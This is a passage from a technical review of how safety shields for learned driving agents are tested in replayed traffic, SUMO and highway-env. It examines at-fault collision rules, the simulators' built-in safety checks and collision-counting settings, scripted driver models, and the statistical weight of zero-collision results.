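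An agent can come to depend on such cues. Bergamini and colleagues found that their planner would not pull away at an intersection if the cars around it were standing still, apparently because it had learned to start when they did. Those cars always start on time in replay, so the planner usually did too, but in reactive traffic they sometimes waited and the planner waited with them. This contributed to the rise in passiveness errors from 32 to 124.

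The size of that rise is uncertain. Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that the simulated drivers in the reactive traffic, which also learned by imitation, were prone to the same hesitation, so some of the 124 errors may be standoffs that real drivers would have ended by driving on.

Replay also hides other drivers' dangerous reactions to a lane change. Suppose the ego vehicle moves into a lane 10 metres ahead of a recorded car, with both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). This gap satisfies the 2020 study's safe-distance formula, which requires 9.6 metres. The recorded car continues at 30 m/s, the gap stays at 10 metres and the test records no problem. A real driver who suddenly found a car that close might brake so hard that the car behind hits them, or swerve into another lane.

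The same example shows why replay cannot check the formula's assumption that the driver behind reacts within 0.32 seconds. If the ego vehicle does not brake after the lane change, the follower's reaction time makes no difference. If it does brake, the recorded follower never reacts, and the researchers may exclude any resulting crash as the follower's fault.

Replaying recorded traffic only partly tests a shield's assumptions. Set-based prediction allows for every movement another car could make within certain limits, but a recorded car makes only one movement, whatever the ego vehicle does. Replay can therefore show that a recorded driver exceeded the limits, but not that the agent's own driving would provoke someone into exceeding them.

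A later Munich study gives some evidence that gaps may be harder to use when traffic reacts. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, tested a shielded agent on replayed highD traffic and in the traffic simulator SUMO. The agent had no collisions in either, but it reached its goal in 93 per cent of the replayed scenarios and only 69 per cent of the SUMO ones. For a second shielded agent, penalised in training whenever the shield corrected it, the rate fell only from 88 to 82 per cent. The two sets of scenarios were different, so reactive traffic may not be the only reason for the drop.

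Researchers still have good reasons to use replay. *DriveE2E* uses it for its 800 urban scenes on the grounds that reactive traffic models are immature and behave unstably at busy intersections. Running such a model for every road user would also have made large tests impractical. Results from Bergamini and colleagues partly support this view. When the ego vehicle drove exactly as in the recording, the learned traffic was on average 3 metres from the real vehicles' positions after five seconds. Replay has no such error, so it is more realistic as long as the agent drives much like the person it replaced.

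### The case for excluding crashes caused by others

If most collisions in replay happen because the other cars cannot brake, a raw collision count is weak evidence of how safely the agent drives. A planner that drives 3 km/h slower than the recorded driver it replaces may be safe and still score badly. Counting those crashes would also reward agents for copying the recorded speed, which is a poor measure of safety.

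In *One Thousand and One Hours*, which introduced the Lyft driving dataset, Houston, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a learned planner on 25-second replayed scenes and counted only the errors that the planner's own actions caused. The errors they left out, such as other cars driving into the ego vehicle, "dominate the total errors".

Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) write in *nuPlan*, which introduces their planning benchmark, that the "vast majority of interventions" in closed-loop simulation occur because the traffic does not react, for example when vehicles naively drive into the ego vehicle. Their evidence is the remark by Houston and colleagues, which concerns one planner on a single 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto. That remark also covers a different problem, that the ego vehicle strays too far from the recorded position for its sensor data to be useful. The rear collisions that Bergamini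 and colleagues counted are better support, although they too come from one planner and the same dataset.

Excluding these crashes also fits the shield's theorem. The Munich shields guarantee only legal safety, which does not cover crashes caused by other drivers breaking the traffic rules. A driver who starts 30 metres behind a gently braking car and still runs into it has broken those rules.

### Exclusion in the later Munich studies

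Later studies from the same group vary in how they handle these crashes. Wang built 3,000 replay scenarios of 40 seconds each from highD and used 30 per cent of them for testing. The unshielded agent collided in 3.07 per cent of tests and the shielded agent in none. After its shield was removed, that agent collided in 29 per cent of tests, much as in the 2020 study.

Wang does not state an exclusion rule. The paper reports in one place that the shielded agents had no accidents in testing, and in another that they do not "cause" any. There may have been few rear-end crashes to exclude, because this shield also keeps a safe distance from the car behind whenever it can. If that is impossible, it still acts to avoid a collision. The ego vehicle can therefore speed up to get away from a replayed car that will not brake.

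Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* reports the crashes separately, which gives some idea of how common they can be. Before training an agent, they ran 2,816 40-second replay scenarios with random actions, which the shield corrected where necessary. The scenarios ended as follows.

| Outcome | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Time ran out | 47.09% |
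| Ego vehicle reached the goal | 23.79% |
| No safe plan at the start | 17.61% |
| Another vehicle caused a collision | 11.51% |
| Ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road | 0% |

The shield's guarantee thus held in every scenario, yet the ego vehicle was in a collision in about 324 of them. A trained agent would probably be in fewer collisions, because it drives less erratically than one that picks actions at random. But these collisions are clearly too common for a report to leave uncounted.

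Wang and Althoff also removed 464 scenarios in which the shield could find no safe plan along the road from the starting position, leaving 2,352 for training and testing. The human drivers in the recordings had driven on from those same positions without crashing, so the filter removes some ordinary but dense traffic. On the remaining scenarios, the shielded agent "has never caused a collision" during training. This claim again does not cover how often other vehicles hit the agent.

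### nuPlan's at-fault rule

Excluding crashes fairly requires a rule for deciding who caused them. Krasowski and colleagues give the rear-end collision as an example but no full definition. The best-known written rule comes from nuPlan. The benchmark's 2021 proposal listed a rate of collisions with other road users, but by the time of *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan penalised only at-fault collisions. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the scenario's score to zero, and hitting a single object, such as a traffic cone, halves it.

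The rule assigns fault from the positions and speeds of the vehicles when they touch. *V-Max* (2025), a training framework that uses the same rule, and Dauner (2023), in a supplement on nuPlan's scoring, describe these cases:

| Contact | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| It hits a stationary vehicle | Yes |
| Another vehicle hits it while it is stationary | No |
| Its front hits a moving vehicle | Yes |
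| A moving vehicle hits its rear | No |
| Its side touches a moving vehicle | Only if it is in an intersection or in more than one lane |

Dauner explains that the rule penalises only at-fault collisions because the other vehicles mostly do not react. Dauner (2024) gives the same reason for NAVSIM, where the other road users always follow their recorded paths. The rule thus corrects for a weakness of the simulator, although its name sounds like a judgement about responsibility.

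nuPlan's approach has one clear advantage over the 2020 study's. A crash that is not the ego vehicle's fault goes unpenalised, but the scenario remains in the test set. Removing the scenario changes the other results as well. Imagine 300 tests in which a shielded agent reaches the goal 236 times, runs out of time 34 times and is hit from behind 30 times. Its success rate is 79 per cent. If the researchers delete the 30 crashes, it becomes 236 out of 270, or 87 per cent. Two agents may also end up with different test sets, because the way an agent drives affects which of its scenarios are deleted.

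### The case against exclusion

The most serious problem with excluding rear-end collisions is that a shield can cause them by triggering fail-safe braking too often. The comparison with unshielded agents then favors shielded ones, because it counts the crashes that braking prevents but not those it causes.

An agent that responds to every situation on a motorway by braking to a halt at 8 m/s² would stop from 30 m/s in under four seconds. Replayed cars would then hit it from behind, but its at-fault collision rate would be zero. The agent would fail to reach its goal, so a reader who checked the goal-completion rate as well as the collision rate would notice the problem. A shield that brakes unnecessarily once in fifty scenarios would be much harder to spot.

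Some rear-end collisions in replay also reveal real mistakes, so excluding them all would discard those along with the harmless ones. Among their own rear-end collisions, Bergamini and colleagues found harmless cases in which the planner had driven a little slower than the recorded car, but also cases in which it had failed to start at a green light.

A rule that assigns fault based on the moment of contact can also leave out what led up to it. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 30 m/s, changes lanes in front of a car travelling at 35 m/s. If it enters 3 metres ahead, the car hits it 0.6 seconds later, while it is probably still across two lanes. If it enters 10 metres ahead, the car hits it after two seconds, when the lane change may be complete. The ego vehicle cut in both times, but if the lane change is complete, the second crash counts as a rear-end collision that is not the ego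 vehicle's fault.

Current versions of the rule disagree on the 3-metre case. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) counts a collision from behind as the ego vehicle's fault if the ego vehicle overlaps two lanes and is drifting sideways by more than 0.3 metres. *nuReasoning* (2026) always assigns fault to a moving vehicle that hits the ego vehicle from behind. Two papers could therefore report different at-fault rates for identical driving.

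Researchers can publish both total and at-fault collision rates rather than go back to counting every contact in replay as the agent's failure. *V-Max* includes both a measure that counts any collision and nuPlan's at-fault measure, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) defines a total and an at-fault collision rate. The latter also measures how sharply an at-fault collision changes the agent's speed, which distinguishes a light tap from a dangerous crash.

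Researchers could also rerun the excluded scenarios with a following car that brakes after a realistic delay. A collision that disappears was probably an artefact of replay, but one that remains should be counted, because the agent may have braked too hard or cut in too closely. In Wang and Althoff's random-action test, this would mean rerunning about 324 scenarios of 40 seconds each, or less than four hours of simulated driving.

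## SUMO's driver models, safety checks and collision counter

Most of the false crashes in replay disappear once the other cars can brake. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, provides such cars, which follow fixed formulas for keeping their distance, changing lanes and crossing intersections. SUMO's developers wrote these formulas to prevent crashes, and SUMO also applies them to the agent's car unless a researcher changes the settings. An agent can therefore have zero collisions in SUMO without a shield or even a sensible policy.

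### The Krauss rule

SUMO's default rule for following another car is a modified version of one by Stefan Krauß. At every time step, each vehicle calculates the highest speed from which it could still stop behind the car ahead. If both cars brake equally hard, the condition that Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give is:

v² / (2b) + vτ ≤ V² / (2b) + g

Here v is the follower's speed, V is the leader's speed, b is their braking deceleration and g is the gap between them. The headway τ is the time allowed before the follower starts to brake. This is the 2020 Munich shield's safe-distance formula, rearranged. Solving for v gives the safe speed:

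v_safe = −bτ + √((bτ)² + V² + 2bg)

SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* sets τ to 1 second and the minimum gap between two cars to 2.5 metres by default. The rule subtracts this minimum gap from the distance to the leader to get g. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* gives a default b of 4.5 m/s² for passenger cars. If the leader drives at 20 m/s and is 52.5 metres ahead, g is 50 metres and the safe speed is 25 m/s. At that speed the follower needs 94.4 metres to stop, which equals the leader's stopping distance of 44.4 metres plus the 50-metre gap. SUMO's code adapts the formula to its time steps, so its values differ slightly.

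The vehicle then takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, its maximum speed and the speed it can reach by accelerating. It subtracts a random amount from that speed to represent imperfect driving. Because the randomness only lowers the speed, it never makes a vehicle exceed the safe speed.

SUMO's default settings are more cautious than the Munich shield's assumptions. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the shield requires a gap of 9.6 metres, while a SUMO driver keeps 32.5 metres. The shield is also designed for braking at up to 11.5 m/s², while SUMO's passenger cars never exceed 9 m/s² by default, even in an emergency. SUMO's cars therefore satisfy both the gap and braking assumptions as long as they stay in their lanes, so a test in SUMO cannot show whether real drivers would.

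In *Potential danger in not using minGap*, a 2020 post on SUMO's mailing list, a developer named Jakob cites an analysis of traffic jams in the highD recordings. The fitted gap was 3.9 metres plus 1.04 seconds times the speed, "with high variance". SUMO's default of 2.5 metres plus 1 second times the speed is close to that average. But SUMO's simulated drivers all aim for at least the default gap, whereas many of the recorded drivers must have kept less than the average.

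### When SUMO's cars can still crash

Krauß proved that his rule prevents crashes, much as researchers prove that a shield is safe. Erdmann and Wagner explain that if every vehicle starts at or below its safe speed, the next update keeps it there. The proof does not cover a vehicle that starts too close to another, so SUMO needs extra checks whenever a car enters the road or changes lane.

The proof also requires that the follower brake no harder than the leader, because the formula only compares where the two cars stop. If the follower can brake at 6 m/s² and the leader brakes at 3 m/s², the follower may plan to brake so late that it hits the leader on the way, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the leader's. SUMO avoids this by having the follower assume that the leader can brake at least as hard as the follower can.

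SUMO's *Safety* page lists the remaining ways for vehicles to crash. The main ones are:

- A driver's τ is shorter than the simulation's time step or the interval between the driver's decisions.
- Drivers misjudge the car ahead, because the researcher has switched on perception errors or made the car's brakes appear weaker than they are.
- Drivers accept less than the safe gap when they change lane.
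- Drivers ignore red lights or vehicles with right of way, or a yellow light is too short for them to stop.
- An outside program forces a vehicle to drive unsafely.

Most of these require deliberately changing the settings. Erdmann and Wagner call the absence of crashes "a show-stopper" for modelling traffic safety. Bugs can also cause collisions. SUMO's *ChangeLog* for version 1.27.1, released in June 2026, lists fixes for a collision at an oddly shaped junction and for safety gaps that were too small. Two studies with identical settings could therefore get different collision counts if they use different versions of SUMO.

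### The checks on the agent's own commands

A learned agent drives a SUMO vehicle through TraCI, an interface that lets an outside program read the simulation and send it commands. SUMO may not carry out those commands as given. According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page, two numbers determine how closely it follows them, and their defaults keep the safety checks on.

The first is the speed mode, whose binary digits switch individual checks on or off. The default, 31, caps any commanded speed at the safe speed from the car-following rule. It also limits acceleration and braking, enforces right of way at intersections and makes the car brake hard for a red light. Mode 0 switches off all these checks, although the car still observes the speed limit and gives way to vehicles already inside an intersection. Mode 96 removes those two checks as well.

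The lane-change mode does the same for steering. By default (mode 1621), SUMO carries out a requested lane change only if it leaves the other drivers enough room to brake. If there isn't enough room, the ego vehicle and the traffic around it adjust their speeds to make some. In mode 0, SUMO ignores the other drivers.

The earlier example can illustrate what the speed mode does. The ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s, 52.5 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, and the policy wrongly commands 30 m/s.

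In the default mode, SUMO calculates a safe speed of 25 m/s and holds the ego vehicle there. The safe speed falls as the gap shrinks, until the ego vehicle is following at 20 m/s at a distance of 22.5 metres. Even if the policy keeps commanding 30 m/s for the rest of the episode, the command has no effect.

Speed mode 0 also turns off the acceleration limit, so the ego vehicle jumps to 30 m/s in a single step. It then closes on the other car at 10 m/s and hits it after 5.25 seconds.

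A shield between the policy and SUMO should stop the command before it gets that far. But the collision count shows whether it did so only if SUMO's own check is off:

| Agent | SUMO's checks on | SUMO's checks off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | No collision | Collision |
| Working shield | No collision | No collision |
| Faulty shield | No collision | Collision |

A researcher who leaves the defaults on may therefore credit the shield with preventing collisions that SUMO prevented. If the unshielded agent runs into the car ahead in the same set-up, the check on its speed was probably off. If it never crashes either, the shielded agent's zero collisions are very weak evidence that the shield works.

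In the default lane-change mode, SUMO also changes the ego vehicle's lane automatically, for instance to overtake or follow its route, unless this conflicts with a request from the agent. The vehicle can therefore make a manoeuvre that the policy never chose and the shield never checked. Modes 256 and 512 stop these automatic changes. Mode 256 still prevents immediate collisions, and mode 512 also enforces safe gaps.

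Surrounding vehicles keep their safety checks when the ego vehicle's are switched off. By default, SUMO's drivers also make a decision at every time step, so their reaction time is one step, which is often 0.1 or 0.2 seconds in driving experiments. If the ego vehicle cuts in at 25 m/s, 5 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s, a SUMO driver who reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 9 m/s² loses only 2.4 metres of the gap. A person who needs one second to react would hit the ego vehicle just as they began to brake. Researchers can slow SUMO's drivers down by lengthening the interval between their decisions.

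### An agent that let SUMO do the braking

*Reward Redesign*, an undated project page about training a car to drive in a ring of traffic, shows how heavily an agent can come to rely on these checks. The car used speed mode 95, which keeps all the default checks except the speed limit. The speed the agent commanded differed from the speed the car then drove in 4,829 of 4,872 logged steps (99.1 per cent).

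The agent had learned to command an acceleration of about 1.5 m/s² almost all the time and leave the braking to SUMO. SUMO's average correction was 0.17 m/s per 0.1-second step, or 1.7 m/s², enough to cancel the agent's usual command. Agents trained with two other learning algorithms learned similar policies. A reward based on traffic flow gives an agent no reason to learn to brake if the simulator always brakes for it.

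The project then switched to speed mode 0 and added its own emergency-braking filter, in effect a simple shield, which braked at 3 m/s² if the gap was about to fall below 2.5 metres. The agent now crashed, because braking at that rate over 2.5 metres can remove a speed difference of at most 3.9 m/s, so the filter acted too late whenever the car was closing in faster. Under mode 95, the same agent and filter would have had almost no collisions, because SUMO keeps the 2.5-metre gap itself and the filter would hardly ever have had to act.

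*Reward Redesign* attributes the crashes mainly to the reward. The agent lost about half a point at every step but only one point for a collision, so it lost the fewest points by crashing early. This explains why the policy learned to crash, but a sound shield should have prevented the crashes regardless of the reward.

The page's eventual solution is to turn SUMO's checks back on and change the reward, which is reasonable for research on traffic flow. The log is more useful for a study of shielding, because comparing commanded and actual speeds shows how much the simulator changed the agent's commands.

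### What the collision counter records

SUMO's count of collisions also depends on settings. For two cars in the same lane, the code published in SUMO's *LCOV* report calculates

gap = (rear of leader) − (front of follower) − k × (minimum gap)

and looks for a negative result. The minimum gap is 2.5 metres by default and k is 1 for most driver models. SUMO therefore logs a collision when the cars are 2 metres apart and have not touched. The developers chose this threshold to expose errors in the default driver model, which should never come that close. Setting k to 0 restricts the count to actual contact.

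This can distort a comparison between agents. A shielded agent that always keeps at least 3 metres clear will never trigger the counter, but an unshielded agent that stops 2 metres behind a queue will, even though it has stopped as an ordinary driver would.

Other settings make the count too low:

| Setting | What the counter misses |
|---|---|
| Junction check off (the default) | Crashes between vehicles whose paths cross inside an intersection |
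| Collision action "none" | All collisions |
| Collision action "teleport" (the default), with a car placed by outside coordinates | Collisions involving that car |
| Long time step and a forced high speed | Collisions in which one car jumps over another |

In SUMO's code, the setting "none" makes the detection routine stop before it compares any vehicles, so it finds no collisions to log. This is easy to miss because the setting is documented as taking no action after a collision, which suggests that the collision is still logged.

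The row on outside coordinates matters when a second simulator moves the ego vehicle and copies its position into SUMO. SUMO's collision detection routine skips any pair that includes such a car, so its log would show zero collisions for the ego vehicle however it drove.

A car can jump over another because SUMO moves vehicles in steps. At 30 m/s with the default one-second step, a car advances 30 metres at once and can pass over a 5-metre car without ever overlapping it. SUMO's own driver models would brake first. But if an outside program forces the speed, the simulator will not detect the collision, as the developer Michael Behrisch confirmed in *Is collision detected if step lenght is high?*, a 2020 mailing-list exchange.

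In SUMO's standard lane model, cars in neighbouring lanes also cannot sideswipe each other, because the model uses a car's width only for drawing.

Teleporting in SUMO can also affect the results. By default, SUMO teleports the rear vehicle in a collision to the next section of its route, or removes it if it is already on the last one. An ego vehicle that drives into the back of a lorry may therefore reappear further along and reach its goal. A script that checks only for arrival, not the collision log, would count this as a success. SUMO also teleports vehicles that have waited too long at an intersection, by default after 300 seconds, so in a long enough episode an overcautious shielded agent could get across without ever finding a safe gap.

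### Shielded agents tested with scripted traffic

The result of the left-turn experiment by Isele and colleagues depends on these settings. They carried out both the 20,000 training runs without a recorded collision and the 1,000 test trials of the trained agents in SUMO. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds from when the shield first classified a turn as safe. Traffic was fairly light, with a 10 per cent chance of a new vehicle each second.

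The paper does not state the speed mode, the lane-change mode or any collision option. If the speed mode was 31, SUMO would have made the ego vehicle give way to approaching cars, which was the shield's main purpose. The paper includes no run with the shield switched off, so its results cannot separate the shield's effect from SUMO's. The collisions at issue would also have happened inside an intersection, where SUMO does not check for them by default.

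Isele and colleagues also measured the distance to the nearest vehicle, which gives some evidence, independent of the collision counter, that the cars did not touch. The smallest distance in training was 4 metres. If that is the gap between the two cars' bodies, it rules out a crash however the counter was set. If it is the distance between the positions that SUMO reports, which mark the middle of each front bumper, it does not quite rule one out, because a car could hit the rear of a 5-metre car with those two points still 4 metres apart. Cars jumping past each other between steps is not a concern here, since a car at the road's top speed of 13.4 m/s moves only 2.7 metres in each 0.2-second step.

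The other drivers may also have behaved less randomly than the paper suggests. They followed the Intelligent Driver Model, another car-following formula, and the paper attributes their randomness to SUMO's driver-imperfection setting. SUMO's current documentation lists that setting for the Krauss model and two others, but not for the Intelligent Driver Model.

Wang's 2022 study from Munich also reports no collisions for its shielded agents in SUMO, and the same questions about the settings apply. One paper that omits the settings doesn't show how common the omission is, but it gives readers a reason to check for them.

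For *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024) built their own simulator, PyAD-RL, instead of using SUMO, so TraCI's hidden checks did not affect their results. They wanted pedestrians crossing the road, buildings that block the view and randomly generated streets, and they write that SUMO either did not support these or had not implemented them. They published the simulator's code.

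Their shield replaces the agent's action with braking at 7 m/s² when another road user has priority and the ego vehicle is running out of room to stop. Where a building hides part of an intersection, the agent acts as if a stationary car behind the building might pull out. The team tested two learned agents with this shield over 1,000 episodes, each with 30 to 120 cars and as many pedestrians.

Haritz and colleagues divide collisions by the agent's average speed, which makes their reported collision rates of 0.05 and 0.10 hard to interpret. Multiplying each rate by that speed gives 1.0 and 2.0, so the agents probably had one and two collisions in 1,000 episodes. The same calculation gives 121 for a simple rule-based driver without the shield.

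The learned policy may have contributed little to this improvement. For the shield combined with the Intelligent Driver Model instead of a learned policy, the calculation gives about two collisions, as few as for one of the learned agents. The published results include no learned agent without the shield.

Haritz and colleagues attribute the learned agents' remaining collisions to the simulated vehicles, which would mean the agents caused none, but they do not state a rule for assigning fault. They also published the total number of collisions, so readers can see that other cars sometimes hit the agent. SUMO's default traffic would seldom have done so.

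## Scripted traffic in highway-env

highway-env is a smaller and simpler simulator than SUMO, and it is common in papers on reinforcement learning and on language models that drive. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source tools for reinforcement learning, maintains it. In the standard task, which the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page describes, the ego vehicle shares a straight four-lane road with 50 other cars for up to 40 seconds. Once a second, the agent chooses to go faster, slow down, idle or change lane to the left or right.

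Researchers often change these settings. *SARAD* (2026), in which a language model helps predict collisions, uses only ten cars, including the ego vehicle, on four lanes.

Unlike SUMO, highway-env does not apply the brakes on the agent's behalf. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026), a script that always chose "idle" crashed in all 100 runs of the simulator's merging task. An agent with no collisions has therefore done something to avoid them. The surrounding cars also help avoid collisions, because two formulas make them brake for the agent's car and stop them from cutting in close ahead of it.

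### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets each car's speed. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives it as:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d\*/d)²]

d\* = d₀ + Tv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, d is the distance to the car ahead and Δv is the speed at which it is closing on that car. The first two terms in the brackets make the car accelerate until it reaches its target speed. The third makes it brake when d is small compared with d\*, its target distance from the car ahead.

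| Symbol | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| a | Comfortable acceleration | 3 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 5 m/s² |
| T | Time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| d₀ | Distance to the car ahead in a traffic jam | 10 m |
| δ | How sharply acceleration fades near the target speed | 4 |

The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* shows that the simulator measures distances between the centres of the cars, which are 5 metres long, so a d₀ of 10 metres leaves 5 metres between bumpers. The simulator also caps acceleration and braking at 6 m/s², whatever the formula gives.

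If two cars travel at 30 m/s, d\* is 10 + 1.5 × 30 = 55 metres, or 50 metres between bumpers. SUMO's default driver keeps 32.5 metres at that speed, and the 2020 Munich shield requires 9.6 metres.

### MOBIL

The rule for changing lane is MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change". Once a second, each scripted car considers the lanes beside it and makes two checks. The first is for safety:

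ã_n ≥ −2 m/s²

where ã_n is the acceleration that the IDM would give the new follower, the car that would end up behind. If that driver would have to brake harder than 2 m/s², the lane change does not happen. The second check is for benefit:

(ã_c − a_c) + p × [(ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o)] ≥ 0.2 m/s²

The first bracket is the acceleration the car itself would gain. The other two are the changes in acceleration for the new follower, the car that would be behind it after the lane change, and the old follower, the car behind it now. The politeness p weights these two changes. It is 0 by default, so a scripted driver changes lane whenever it would gain at least 0.2 m/s² and the change passes the safety check.

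Although the scripted cars' politeness is set to zero, they must still pass a strict safety check, which blocks a lane change if it would make the car behind brake harder than 2 m/s². If a scripted car is about to move in front of the ego vehicle, with both travelling at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle already at its target speed, the IDM would have the ego vehicle brake at 3 × (55/d)², where d is the distance between the cars' centres. This stays below the limit only if d is at least 67 metres, which leaves 62 metres between bumpers. If the scripted car is 5 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, it needs 86 metres between bumpers. An agent in this traffic will therefore hardly ever face a sharp cut-in, although handling those is one of the main purposes of a motorway shield.

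### A cut-in 5 metres ahead

The agent can cut in much more sharply than that. Take the same cut-in as in the SUMO example, at 25 m/s and 5 metres, bumper to bumper, ahead of a scripted car travelling at its target speed of 30 m/s. The centres are 10 metres apart and the closing speed is 5 m/s, so:

d\* = 10 + 1.5 × 30 + (30 × 5) / (2√15) ≈ 74.4 m

acceleration = 3 × [1 − 1 − (74.4/10)²] ≈ −166 m/s²

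No car can brake at 166 m/s², and the simulator limits braking to 6 m/s². But the scripted driver has no reaction time. It recalculates its acceleration at every simulation step, 15 times a second by default, so it brakes at its limit almost at once. Slowing by 5 m/s at 6 m/s² uses up 5² / (2 × 6) ≈ 2.1 metres of the gap, and the cars do not touch.

As in SUMO, a driver who takes one second to react would hit the ego vehicle. That driver would need 7.1 metres with the same brakes as the scripted car.

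At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the scripted driver, which reacts instantly, needs 8.3 metres to avoid a crash, and the driver with the slower reaction needs 18.3 metres. If the agent cuts in and leaves a gap between those two distances, the manoeuvre counts as safe driving by the agent, although only the follower's instant reaction prevented a crash. The scripted traffic can therefore account for part of a zero-collision result in highway-env.

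One second may be too pessimistic for some real drivers. An attentive person may see an indicator, or a car drifting towards the line, and slow down early, whereas a scripted driver responds only to cars in its own lane or the lane it is moving into. Some shields would also forbid this cut-in. The Munich safe-distance formula, for example, requires about 22 metres here, even with its reaction time of 0.32 seconds. The credit is therefore most doubtful for agents without such a rule.

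The collision count also leaves out any crash the cut-in causes further back. In the Farama Foundation's code for the standard task, a crash ends the episode early only if it involves the ego vehicle. The faster version, highway-fast-v0, doesn't check for crashes between other cars at all.

### The aggressive and defensive drivers

highway-env also includes an "aggressive" and a "defensive" type of driver, which sound like a way to test an agent in rougher traffic. Both replace the IDM with a simpler formula, in which braking grows in proportion to how far the car is inside its wanted distance.

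| Setting | Standard | Aggressive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Braking for each metre inside the wanted distance | Set by the IDM | 0.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Gain needed to change lane | 0.2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Braking a lane change may impose on the new follower | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Politeness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking limit | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
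| Reaction delay | None | None | None |

The aggressive driver has a longer desired time gap than the standard one and needs a bigger advantage before it changes lane. In the cut-in example, its desired distance is 85 metres and the actual distance is 10, so its formula gives about 38 m/s² of braking. The defensive driver's formula gives about 150 m/s². The simulator caps both at 6 m/s², so both cars close the gap by the same 2.1 metres before it stops shrinking.

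The "aggressive" and "defensive" types may not differ at all in the standard highway task. An older version of the task's code randomises the behaviour of all the other cars at the start of an episode. For these two types, the code replaces the acceleration settings with random values from one shared range. Their remaining settings are the same, so a study that compared the two types in that version would have compared two random samples from the same population of drivers.

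A researcher who wants to know how much the traffic helps prevent collisions would learn more by giving following cars a reaction delay, or by letting scripted cars change lanes even when this forces the car behind to brake at more than 2 m/s².

### Shields that predict with the simulator's own formulas

Some shields use the IDM and MOBIL to predict what other drivers will do. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) trains several automated cars to merge among simulated human drivers. Before each action, its shield predicts every nearby car's path over the next few steps. If two paths come too close, the shield tries the other actions and picks the one that keeps the largest minimum distance.

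The shield predicts the human drivers with the IDM and MOBIL, and the simulator moves them with the same two models plus some random noise. Apart from the noise, the shield correctly predicts how every driver will respond. Such a shield could approve the 5-metre cut-in if its minimum distance were small enough, because it would correctly predict that the follower brakes at once. On a road, the follower would brake a second or more later than predicted, and a test in this traffic would not reveal this error.

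The paper calls the two models "extremely safety-focused" and uses this to justify assuming that human drivers never hit one another. This assumption is reasonable inside the simulator, but it is also a reason not to treat the collision count as an estimate for real traffic.

### An on-ramp study that did not reach zero

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a merging scenario built in highway-env, with IDM drivers on the main road. The ego vehicle starts on a ramp, 80 metres before a 70-metre merge zone. The shield predicts the ego vehicle's path five steps ahead and assumes that other cars hold their speed. If a lane change would put the ego vehicle in the stretch of road that another car is about to cover, the shield slows the ego vehicle down instead. A car that brakes stays within that stretch, so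 the constant-speed assumption is mostly conservative in this traffic.

The team trained the agent in medium traffic and tested it over 400 episodes at each of three densities.

| Agent | High density | Medium density | Low density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Safety constraint in training, no shield | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Safety constraint and shield, simpler learning rule | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

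The figures are collisions per episode. In the discussion, the paper gives the medium-density rate as 0.05, which "indicates 2 collisions for 400 runs". The 0.05 is clearly a slip, because 2 collisions in 400 runs is a rate of 0.005, which matches the results table.

The agent without a shield has the same collision rates as the full method, so the results give no evidence that the shield prevents collisions after training. Each test had only one to four collisions, too few to show or rule out a small effect. Li and colleagues do report other benefits. In high-density traffic, for example, the average safety cost, which also covers risky behaviour short of a crash, is 0.23 for the unshielded agent and 0.02 for the full method.

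The density labels are also doubtful. The paper sets the distance between cars to a fixed safety distance plus ρ times the speed, with ρ between 0.5 and 0.7 for "low" density and between 0.8 and 1 for "high" density. As printed, these values give the high-density traffic larger gaps.

### Tuning until the count is zero

Li and colleagues explain why they had collisions when the 2021 merging study had reported none. Their merge zone is shorter, 70 metres against 100, and they train one car rather than several that cooperate. They also write that the earlier method reaches zero collisions only "with proper hyper-parameter tuning", meaning a careful choice of the settings that the agent does not learn. They add that this tuning would be hard to carry over to new environments.

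One of those settings is how many steps ahead the shield looks. The 2021 study found that eight or nine worked best. A shield that looks fewer steps ahead can run out of safe actions a few steps later. Looking further ahead makes the shield too cautious because the noise in the other cars' motion builds up.

A count of zero collisions is weaker evidence if the team tuned the agent on the same episodes it reports. Suppose a team tries ten settings, each with a true collision rate of 0.5 per cent, and tests each one in 400 episodes. Each setting has a 13 per cent chance of finishing without a collision, and if the tests are independent, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the ten does. The team could then publish that setting with a collision rate of zero, although it is no safer than the other nine.

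Testing the chosen setting on fresh episodes solves this problem. The 2021 study reports using cross-validation to choose the number of lookahead steps, which normally keeps the episodes used for selection separate from those used for testing. But fresh episodes in the same simulator use the same scripted drivers. The best lookahead depends on how much noise the researchers add to those drivers, so a lookahead chosen this way may be a poor choice for human drivers, who are less predictable.

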